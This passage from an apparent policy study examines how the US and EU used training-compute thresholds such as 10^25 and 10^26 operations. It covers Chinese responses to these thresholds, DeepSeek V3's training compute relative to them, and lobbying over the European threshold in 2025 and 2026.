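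BIS treated training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It chose 10^26 because the weights of models below that threshold were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Both BIS and the Treasury based their thresholds on how far other countries had come. The Treasury had set its notification threshold low enough to catch Chinese models, whereas BIS set its own high enough to cover only what foreigners could not easily get elsewhere.

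In the framework, BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training it had taken more than 10^26 operations. The control would therefore "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it, whenever somebody published a stronger open-weight model.

Countries fell into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced few new restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, still faced a presumption that BIS would refuse them advanced chips. Buyers in all other countries could import chips up to a national allocation, and companies that accepted security conditions could buy more. Companies based in the first group could move controlled weights anywhere except to the embargoed countries.

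Besides American models, the control applied to weights that a developer produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A Chinese company that trained a closed model with more than 10^26 operations on such chips in, say, Malaysia would have needed an American licence to bring its own weights home. No Chinese company had trained a model with that much compute.

Where companies in the middle group of countries qualified for large data centres, BIS set their chip allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models required. The allowances were to grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, so that the companies could advance without catching up. BIS said its chip-licensing policy would let users in these countries develop any model outside the frontier, so "frontier" here means a level that a country needs special permission to reach.

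US officials openly stated their aim of keeping America's lead. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites a 2018 statute under which national security requires that the United States "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". The same documents also describe specific dangers, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. American law treats leadership as part of security, so Chinese readers who see a wish for advantage in the text are right. Whether that wish is legitimate depends on how dangerous the models would be in Chinese hands.

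But what helps the United States does not necessarily help its companies. American firms worried that the framework would make them less competitive and give Chinese rivals an opening, according to an analysis by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz that CISS (2025), a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, summarised for Chinese readers. Unlike the chip limits, the weights control probably denied China little, because developers of the most advanced closed models already guarded their weights closely and were unlikely to sell them to Chinese customers.

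The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so no exporter ever had to comply with them. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with countries relegated to a second tier. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by March 2026 Washington was combining a tiered review of chip exports with a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad.

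### Chinese responses

Beijing opposed both rules in broad terms. Global Times' *China lodges representations to US over investment restrictions* (2024) reports that two days after the Treasury issued the investment rule, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and discriminating against China. A spokesperson said that most activities in the restricted industries had nothing to do with national security, and urged Washington to define the concept's boundaries clearly. A threshold of 10^23 would have illustrated this complaint well, since it covers many ordinary commercial models, but the ministry objected to the restrictions as a whole and did not use that example.

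The ministry's response to the Diffusion Framework mentioned models but concentrated on trade. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) quotes the ministry's objections to tighter controls on chips and "model parameters", and to American interference in other countries' normal trade with China. A day later a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China". This directly alleges a motive, but it concerns export controls in general and doesn't address how the United States measures a model.

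Experts quoted in the state press expressed similar views. *Experts pan latest US export controls* (Fan, 2025) reports predictions that the framework would disrupt global supply chains and push Chinese companies to invest more in their own chips.

The most developed argument is in Internet Law Review's *Trump's Election Victory* (2024), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. One of its headings gives the policy's goal as curbing China's independent innovation, but the article also cites a 2023 Georgetown University study that found this unlikely to work. According to the study, American investors had little influence on Chinese AI development because most of the money was Chinese, and restricting those investors was unlikely to stop that development. The commentators infer that the practical aim was to gather information on who was investing in what, as a basis for further measures.

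They also expect a chilling effect. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury did not define how much checking of a target company is enough, so cautious investors might leave China altogether. They argue that the Treasury wrote the exemptions to spare American capital, since most passive investment in Chinese shares and bonds could continue. This argument is about protecting American investors, and the compute thresholds play no part in it. If the Georgetown finding is right, Chinese AI companies did not depend on American money, which limits how much the rule could have helped their American competitors.

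Only the lawyers paid close attention to the compute thresholds. In July 2024, Li Sheng and Zi Wendi (2024), in *Reverse CFIUS 实施细则征求意见稿详解*, singled out the proposed thresholds as the clearest sign that the Treasury was tightening its approach to AI. Gunderson Dettmer (2024), an American firm writing in Chinese, warned in the headline of *美国对华投资限制渐明朗* that China's "high-compute" model companies might become closed to American investors.

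After the final rule appeared, Li Sheng, Ying Jia and Zi Wendi (2024) reviewed the Treasury's reasoning in another Han Kun note, *尘埃落定，Reverse CFIUS 最终规则出台*. They concluded that the AI thresholds had "basically" followed the current state of Chinese AI development, and called the restrictions stricter and more targeted than before. This is close to saying that the United States set the thresholds with China in mind. The Treasury's own explanation supports that reading fully for the notification threshold and partly for the ban. But the lawyers were explaining the rule to clients, and did not call the thresholds unfair or claim that they protect American companies.

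Later law-firm guides describe the controls as part of a geopolitical contest, then turn to compliance. Duan Zhichao, Jiang Ruixin and colleagues (2025), in *AI 管制前沿*, say American export controls have grown from a technical restriction into a geostrategic tool, then explain how Chinese companies can obtain chips lawfully. Liu Xiayi, Jiang Ruixin and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, warn that American controls are spreading to model training and rented computing. Zhong Lun's *人工智能3.0* (2025), a collection from another large firm, has a chapter titled "From blockade to breakout". The vocabulary is political, but firms that advise on cross-border deals have commercial reasons to stress both the danger and the need for advice.

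The Chinese government also had access to the technical reasoning. On 19 May 2025 CCID, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published *人工智能扩散框架* (CCID 2025), a Chinese version of the main parts of the Diffusion Framework. The ministry's leaders come first on CCID's circulation list. In a neutral note, the translator describes the framework as an attempt to strengthen control over chips and models and to build an ecosystem that the United States and its allies can trust, and hopes the translation will be useful to the relevant Chinese departments. CCID did not criticize the 10^26 threshold. The translation gave Chinese officials a full account of how a government could use such a threshold to control exports, although the United States was already withdrawing the framework.

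*美国人工智能管控政策与企业出海风险* (Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, 2026), a July 2026 report for Chinese companies expanding abroad, comes closer to alleging incumbent protection. It argues that Washington loosens the rules for US companies in the name of light regulation and technology exports, while putting pressure on foreign ones through export controls, investment screening and fines. The alleged advantage comes from treating companies differently by nationality, which a government can do with or without a compute threshold.

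### Whether export-control lines explain safety lines

A critic might still argue that, because the United States uses training compute to hold China back, the safety thresholds may have had that purpose from the start. The Treasury took its definition of an AI system from the safety order and chose training compute as a measure to be consistent with it. BIS used the order's figure of 10^26. A law-firm note on LexBlog said the Treasury's thresholds appeared to align with those of the EU's AI Act.

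The Treasury's choice of numbers is evidence against this. To reach Chinese companies, it rejected 10^26 and chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^23. The safety order's 10^26 covered no Chinese model, so officials who meant it to burden Chinese developers would have picked a lower number. The match with Europe proves little, because European negotiators had settled on 10^25 more than ten months before the Treasury's final rule.

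BIS's reuse of 10^26 is harder to dismiss, because the US first used that number to require safety reports and later to separate what Americans had from what others could get. But as long as American companies have the most computing power, any very high compute threshold will coincide with the American lead, whatever its purpose. American officials could also reply that the two rules address the same dangers. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, that is a reason both to test it at home and to keep its weights from an adversary.

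A narrower suspicion, about how governments use existing thresholds, has better support. Once one law has established a way of counting operations, another agency can easily attach a restriction to the count. A commenter had asked the Treasury to ban investment on the basis of a company's computing clusters as well as its models. In its final text, the Treasury replied that this resembled a reporting requirement in the safety order, and that it intended to consider something similar in a future update.

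## January 2025: how DeepSeek was used against the thresholds

On 20 January 2025, a week after the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and anyone could download it. Within that week, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, American AI policy swung "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". By coincidence, President Trump revoked Biden's safety order, including its 10^26 reporting duty, on the day R1 came out.

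DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3 matters more for compute thresholds because almost all of the computation went into training it. It performed about as well as the leading American models of 2024, yet its training compute was far below both the European and American thresholds. Critics had warned for years that a model under the thresholds would match the leading ones, and V3 gave them an example.

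Chinese scholars and commentators celebrated the two models as the end of an American belief that only enormous computing power leads to advanced AI. Hardly any of them attacked compute thresholds, although the thresholds rest partly on the same belief.

### V3 and the thresholds

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both of the numbers that the usual approximation needs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

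C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's estimated training compute is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek published no total, but small errors in the estimate would not bring it up to either threshold. Preparing the model for longer texts and training it to follow instructions added less than five percent to the chip time.

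| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Not public | Not public | 2 × 10^25 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| A dense model of V3's size (hypothetical) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6 | 0.6 |

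The chip time supports the estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the main training run, or about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai news magazine, gives 30.8 million hours for Llama 3.1, which implies almost the same rate.

The figure for GPT-4 is less certain because OpenAI has never published one. Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, writes in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025) that GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. By the same approximation, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Seventy times that is about 2.2 × 10^25, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, although Li gives no source and the two figures may not be independent. By either figure, V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

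In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek judged it comparable overall to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best American models of 2024. V3 beat an early version of o1 on one mathematics test, but it did worse than the American models on factual questions in English and slightly worse than Claude on software engineering. American analysts broadly accepted the comparison. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* describes V3 as matching GPT-4.

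R1 added little to the total. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the further training used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours and then for another 80, and preparing data took about 5,000 chip-hours. That comes to about 147,000 chip-hours, or about five percent of V3's. Even if each chip-hour performed as many operations as in V3's main run, the further training took only about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, bringing the total for V3 and R1 to about 3.5 × 10^24.

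The European compute presumption would therefore cover GPT-4, a model from March 2023, but not V3 or R1, which were probably better. The US Treasury had chosen the thresholds in the American investment rule with Chinese models in mind. V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, was well above the threshold for notifying the Treasury but below the one for a ban. An American could apparently have invested in DeepSeek after V3, as long as the investor notified the Treasury and none of the rule's other grounds for a ban applied.

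### How DeepSeek saved computation

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Li Guojie explains that a layer of V3 contains 256 specialised experts and one shared expert that processes every token. For each token, the model scores all the specialised experts and runs only the eight with the highest scores.

In this design, a few experts can receive most of the tokens while the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but too heavy a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the model selects. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bonus of any overloaded expert and raises that of any underused one.

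Several other techniques made the operations faster without reducing their number. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and added up intermediate results at higher precision. In trials, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

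Communication was another bottleneck. V3's experts are spread across many machines, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets the chips do both at once, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

Compute thresholds count an 8-bit multiplication as one operation, the same as a 16-bit one. DeepSeek's faster arithmetic and better scheduling therefore saved time and money but did not put V3 any further below the thresholds. V3 took roughly an eleventh of the chip time and operations that Llama 3.1 did, so its sparse design can account for nearly all of the difference in chip time. The engineering let DeepSeek train a model spread across many machines as fast per chip as Meta trained a dense one.

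Chinese accounts of V3 often describe two more techniques. DeepSeek trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, which may help it learn more from the same text. The model also compresses the record it keeps of a text while working on it. Li reports that this record takes only five to 13 percent of the memory that other large models need for theirs, which mainly makes V3 cheaper to use.

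R1's training was cheap for a different reason. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a simple program can check, such as mathematics with a definite result or code that must pass a test. The model answers each question 16 times, and the software rates each answer against the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward. Suppose that four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a rating of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. The usual method needs a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be, and this one does not.

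DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's answers also grew much longer, sometimes to thousands of tokens. Part of R1's ability therefore comes from computation done when the model is used, which training thresholds do not measure.

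### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million cost that shocked investors by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster rather than on rented chips, and *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday* points out that the cluster cost far more than $5.5 million to assemble.

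Chinese accounts often set the figure beside much larger American ones without this caveat. Xinmin Weekly compared it with $100 million for GPT-4o. *DeepSeek 技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势*, by Wu Wenjun, Liao Xingchuang and Zhao Jinkun of Beihang University (2025), gives about $100 million for Claude 3 and $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But American companies have not published their training costs, and according to Just Security, the sums their executives mention probably include hardware, staff and research. Ratios of one to 18 or one to 34 may therefore compare the cost of one training run with that of a whole research programme.

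These omissions matter less for a compute threshold than for a budget. Salaries and abandoned experiments do not count towards the operations that went into a model, so including them would not have brought V3 closer to 10^25. A law with a cost condition, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, would have had to specify which expenses counted.

A more serious omission is compute used by another company. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, notes that V3 frequently claimed to be an OpenAI model, and thinks DeepSeek probably trained it on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, the 3.3 × 10^24 operations do not include all the computation behind V3's abilities. V3 would then be weaker evidence that clever algorithms can replace computing power, but stronger evidence that a compute threshold can miss a capable model. It might even have been treated differently under the investment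 rule, which counts the compute of both models when one is trained on the other's output. Adding GPT-4's estimated total would put V3 well above the threshold for a ban.

Li Guojie gives an example in which the borrowing is undisputed. Shortly after R1, a team under the Stanford scientist Fei-Fei Li trained a model called s1 on 16 Nvidia chips in 26 minutes, for less than $50. By Li Guojie's account, it outperformed the early version of o1. If the chips ran at the rate V3's did, the training took about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold. But the team had started from Alibaba's Qwen and trained it on answers from Google's Gemini, so s1 depended on expensive training that two large companies had already done.

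### Chinese arguments about computing power

Li's article, written within three weeks of R1's release, credits DeepSeek with breaking two "superstitions" (迷信): that AI can be developed only with high computing power and high investment, and that an advantage in chip manufacturing amounts to hegemony in AI technology. He says the American government, the leading AI companies and investors all came to believe that AI requires huge computing power, and that Washington therefore expected to dominate the field by controlling the sale of Nvidia's chips.

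He mainly criticises the scaling laws, which he argues are generalisations from a few years' experience at OpenAI and elsewhere, not laws like Newton's. For investors, he says, they amount to a bet on one technical route. Steady gains in performance have required exponential growth in resources, and he expects this trend to stop at some point, as it did with the speed of airliners.

Despite his talk of superstition, Li says there is no basis for declaring that scaling has run its course, and that DeepSeek's success does not refute the importance of computing power. He expects running models to become the main source of demand for it. The Beihang researchers are more skeptical of scaling, and argue that expanding models is not a sustainable path to human-level AI, either technically or economically. They expect more from further training after the initial run and from letting models work longer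 on each answer, though the latter also takes a great deal of computation.

Wu Yanjun, deputy director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes DeepSeek's method as using software to make up for hardware (以软补硬). In *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (2025), he writes that a gap has opened in the "high wall" of a computing monopoly, so small companies, research institutes and even individuals can now take part.

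Wu cites a well-known experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices takes about seven hours with a simple Python program and 0.41 seconds with the best-tuned program. Both programs carry out the same roughly 137 billion arithmetic operations, so a compute threshold would treat them identically. The example supports the view that good software can partly replace better chips, which is an argument about export controls, but it has no bearing on whether a count of operations is a good measure of a model.

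Other writers drew political conclusions. In a 2025 symposium in the journal *E-Government*, Qiu Lin, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, calls DeepSeek a hammer blow showing that nobody has to pile up computing power blindly, that rules can be rewritten and that the weak can challenge hegemony. Li similarly calls China a "rule rewriter" (规则改写者). Li is referring to the terms of technical competition, not legislation. Qiu does not mean legislation either, and most of Qiu's essay is about AI in government offices.

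At an academic roundtable on 21 February 2025, Wang Xingfu, a professor of philosophy at Fudan University, said that DeepSeek had broken the scaling law and that its free and open release had broken America's monopoly and hegemony in AI. He conceded that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had just released, performed better than DeepSeek's model, but objected that it was wasteful because it had needed 200,000 Nvidia chips and, by his figures, more than 260 times R1's electricity. But if a company with far more chips produced a better model within a month of R1, the scaling law held up better than he had claimed.

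Wang doubted that human-level AI was worth pursuing, and argued that people must set limits on AI's development if it proves dangerous. He was hostile to American dominance but sympathetic to the kind of restriction that a threshold can help enforce.

The most direct statement about American motives comes from Guo Jin, head of research at the Shanghai branch of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank. Guo told Xinmin Weekly that DeepSeek had shifted the race from computing power to data and algorithms, and had thwarted an American ambition to stop other countries from innovating and to monopolise AI. He was speaking of American policy as a whole and did not mention how any law defines a powerful model.

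### Why computing power still mattered

The same issue of Xinmin Weekly also contains one of the better replies to its own experts. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, but by mid-February they were above their level before the fall. Google's parent company planned to spend $75 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, up 42 percent in a year, and Amazon planned to spend at least $100 billion. The magazine explained this with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. It said that coal consumption rose tenfold when British steam engines became three times as efficient. It also reported that two Chinese technology companies had rushed to buy Nvidia chips to run DeepSeek's models for their customers.

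Efficient methods also help those who already have the most chips, and DeepSeek had published many of its own. Suppose a developer learns to get GPT-4's performance from a sixth of the compute. If it still uses 2 × 10^25 operations, it should get a model that would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 with the older methods. Just Security argues on these grounds that DeepSeek's advances made computing power more important, and that DeepSeek itself could have trained a stronger model with more chips.

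Later evidence supports this reply. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 was perhaps the most capable Chinese model yet, but about eight months behind the best American ones, and that the gap was widening. As an American agency, the institute is not a neutral judge of Chinese technology, but a widening gap is what one would expect if efficient methods spread quickly but chips do not.

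DeepSeek also depended on advanced American chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Ball describes as very close in performance to the chips that American laboratories used. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export controls, and the US government banned its sale to China a year later. Wu Yanjun lists the limited supply of Nvidia chips and Nvidia's control of the software that runs on them among the main obstacles to Chinese self-reliance in AI. Li agrees that DeepSeek still relied partly on that software.

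This weakens the claim that chips no longer confer an advantage, but it does little to defend a fixed compute threshold. A regulator wants to know whether a particular model can do serious harm. If 3.3 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a dangerous model, that model is still dangerous when someone else uses ten times as many to train a better one.

### The missing legal argument

It is hard to find a Chinese legal scholar who used DeepSeek in 2025 to argue against the thresholds in American or European law. The closest argument comes from Lü Benfu, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *DeepSeek能否牵起中欧AI合作*, a discussion that the news site Huanqiu published in February 2025. Lü notes that DeepSeek needed far less computing power than ChatGPT, and that computing power was where the United States had tried to encircle China. A few paragraphs later he says that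 Europe's rules work mainly as a brake, and that too many restrictions at an early stage slow a technology down. These points could support an argument against the 10^25 threshold, but Lü doesn't mention it, and he describes European regulation as harming Europeans.

Chinese proposals for new law after DeepSeek dealt with problems other than compute thresholds. In the *E-Government* symposium, He Zhe, a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asked for legislation on where people may use general-purpose AI and which devices may connect to it, decided case by case. Fan Li's priorities in the legal commentary *DeepSeek's Breakthrough and Transformation* are privacy, intellectual property, false output and security. Fan Li does worry about companies using the law to hold back competitors, but through intellectual property litigation.

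Li Guojie writes that leading American AI companies have long exaggerated the safety risks of open-source AI and tried to suppress it through regulation. This accusation fits the incumbent-protection reading closely because it alleges a motive and names the beneficiaries. Li gives no example, though he could have cited a 2024 American bill, described by Ball, that almost became law and would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of the most advanced open-weight models. The bill's existence does not show that the companies wanted it, or that they wanted it for selfish reasons. Meta, one of the largest American developers, was releasing its own models openly at the time, and the AI Diffusion Framework exempted open-weight models. Li's charge is also about how developers release models, not how much compute they use.

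Western writers did make the case against the thresholds. Bertuzzi's *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (February 2025) reported that efficient training and reinforcement learning were undermining the EU's main method of designating models, before the rules had taken effect. Van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025) used DeepSeek to argue that regulators who rely primarily on compute miss how AI affects people and society.

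In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the Oxford researcher Caputo wrote that laws on frontier AI largely assume that greater capability comes from ever larger initial training runs, at a time when leading companies were turning to other methods. Li calls a similar belief a superstition. But Caputo attributes the assumption to lawmakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and China alike, and so does not treat it as an American device.

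### From a missed model to a motive

People who cite DeepSeek against compute thresholds may be claiming that developers can now get the same capability from less compute, that a fixed threshold misses capable models, that compute-based rules wrongly treat the American route as the only one, or that the threshold was set to protect that route. V3 is good evidence for some of these claims but no evidence for others.

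V3 is clear evidence that a given level of capability had come to require less training compute, although the change was less sudden than it seemed. According to Just Security, better algorithms usually halve the compute needed for training every eight months. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At that pace, GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations would have shrunk to about 3.2 × 10^24, which is almost exactly what V3 took. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 matched later models that were stronger than the original GPT-4, so it was probably somewhat ahead of the trend.

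V3 also shows that a fixed threshold misses capable models. On the same trend, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed only 10^25 operations by November 2023, a month before the European negotiators agreed on that number. Any competent developer with enough chips, American or Chinese, could soon have trained such a model with less. Defenders of thresholds had anticipated this problem, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. The European law has one, and also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. An American law that relied on 10^26 alone would not have covered V3.

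The charge that compute-based rules mistake the American route to capable models for the only one is partly right. It is fair against a law that treats every model below the threshold as harmless, because such a law depends on there being no other route. A threshold that serves as a first filter requires only that models trained with very large amounts of compute tend to be capable, which can be true even if there are other routes.

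The two routes also probably divide less clearly by country than the Chinese commentary implies. Google researchers did much of the early work on large mixture-of-experts models, and DeepSeek's report cites it. Li himself says that DeepSeek's techniques were not wholly original and that the company perfected what others had published. DeepSeek introduced V3 as a scaled-up version of its earlier models, so it was also following the scaling law, on a smaller budget.

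V3 does not support the claim that anyone set the thresholds to protect American companies. A threshold can miss an efficient model because the people who chose it were protecting incumbents, but also because they were in a hurry, had only GPT-4 to go by, or underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. V3 is consistent with all of these explanations. Evidence of a protective purpose would have to come from the people who set the numbers in late 2023, when DeepSeek was only a few months old. For the European number, Wang Zijian's thesis points to the influence of European start-ups.

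V3 fell below the thresholds, which also counts against the claim that they protect incumbents, at least where the protection is supposed to come from the cost of compliance. The European compute presumption would have required paperwork from OpenAI but not from DeepSeek. The investment rule did aim to keep money from Chinese developers, but V3's compute alone was not enough for even that rule to ban Americans from investing in DeepSeek.

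## 2025 to 2026: whom the thresholds burdened

When European negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 operations in December 2023, it covered one or two models, all American. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed it. The threshold was still the same in August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine these models' developers. By then, California and New York had passed laws with a threshold ten times higher, which no Chinese model was known to have reached.

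American incumbents did not seem to think these rules protected them. The best-documented request to raise the European threshold came from Microsoft, and American writers complained that European rules were helping China.

### Why the European threshold did not move

*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a spring 2025 article by the British law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman. He said that many models had probably passed the threshold already, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He also said that the threshold should change over time and that capability benchmarks should supplement it.

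The two developments require opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt many ordinary large models, but it would also exclude DeepSeek's V3, which used about a thirtieth of that compute. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover V3, along with many weaker models trained less efficiently with the same compute. No single threshold solves both problems, which is presumably why Regnier mentioned benchmarks.

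The Commission had promised to cut red tape after criticism from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, and JD Vance, the American vice-president. Pinsent Masons thought a higher threshold would fit that promise. The firm also thought the Commission would very likely consider designating DeepSeek individually, whatever its compute.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the 10^25 threshold and added a lower one. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, explains that a model counts as "general-purpose" from 10^23 operations if it can also do many kinds of task. A model that only forecasts the weather or transcribes speech does not qualify. The lower threshold matches the notification threshold in the American investment rule, which V3 had easily exceeded.

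In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief EU governments the following month on its plans for the threshold. In October the Commission's research arm published six studies on compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the use of a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

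The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 could have changed the compute threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later dates for high-risk uses of AI, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, but no new compute threshold. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was still presenting an advisory body with a review of AI capabilities and incidents.

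The European threshold had thus come to cover many companies behind the leaders too, which can favour incumbents. But there is a more ordinary explanation than a wish to protect them. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping up with the technology and keeping the law predictable, and a company planning a long training run wants to know which rules will apply when it ends.

### Who asked for a higher threshold

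In June 2025 Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the German economy ministry a three-page paper called *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. It asks for a threshold of 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August, arguing that 10^25 covered a broader range of less capable models than the law intended. The German parliament's Lobbyregister lists the paper in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) as one of six on the AI Act that the subsidiary sent to the ministry in just over six months.

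Microsoft supported a compute threshold in 2023. In 2025 it still preferred compute as a proxy "for now" over training data size or money invested, but it called capability tests the best measure and wanted developers to be able to choose them instead.

Microsoft's most specific objection concerned companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft guidelines, a modified model could count as a systemic risk if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 operations. If a small company spent 2 × 10^23 operations adapting a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25. The company could then face the duties of a systemic-risk developer, although it had done only about two percent of the computation. It might not know how much compute the original training used, because the original developer has to disclose that only to regulators. Microsoft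 added that companies might avoid small safety improvements in order to stay below the threshold.

Chinese start-ups that build on other companies' models faced the same difficulty under the American investment rule. Here the objection came from Microsoft, one of the world's largest technology companies, which also had an interest of its own. Its cloud platform offers other developers' models, and the company asks in the same paper that responsibility for those models stay with whoever made them.

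A European threshold of 10^26 would have helped some American developers, but not those with the largest models. It would have helped Chinese developers more because, by the October 2026 estimates, it would have exempted every model they had released.

Other business groups made similar complaints. BSA (2025), a software industry association, said that a "rigid, compute-based threshold" created legal uncertainty and might misidentify which companies the law covers. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, a paper setting out German industry's demands, asked the Commission to revise the thresholds for systemic risk. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argued that a single compute threshold favours one way of building AI over others, which a law should not do. The think tank that published their paper received support for the project from Amazon,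 Microsoft and others, though the authors are responsible for its content.

Mistral's position had also changed since 2023, when the French company was below the threshold. In July 2025 it joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and more than 40 other companies in asking the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. According to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025), they called the proposed rules for powerful models a threat to innovation. The Commission refused the postponement. Two weeks later, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as developers that the new rules for large models would affect.

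Lobbying shows what companies feared, which may differ from how much a rule burdens them. A market leader can also publicly oppose a rule and still benefit if it burdens rivals more. But that is harder to argue when the leader is asking for a change that would relieve those rivals too.

### The first enforcement

The duties for large models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a company for refusing to answer. The powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters.

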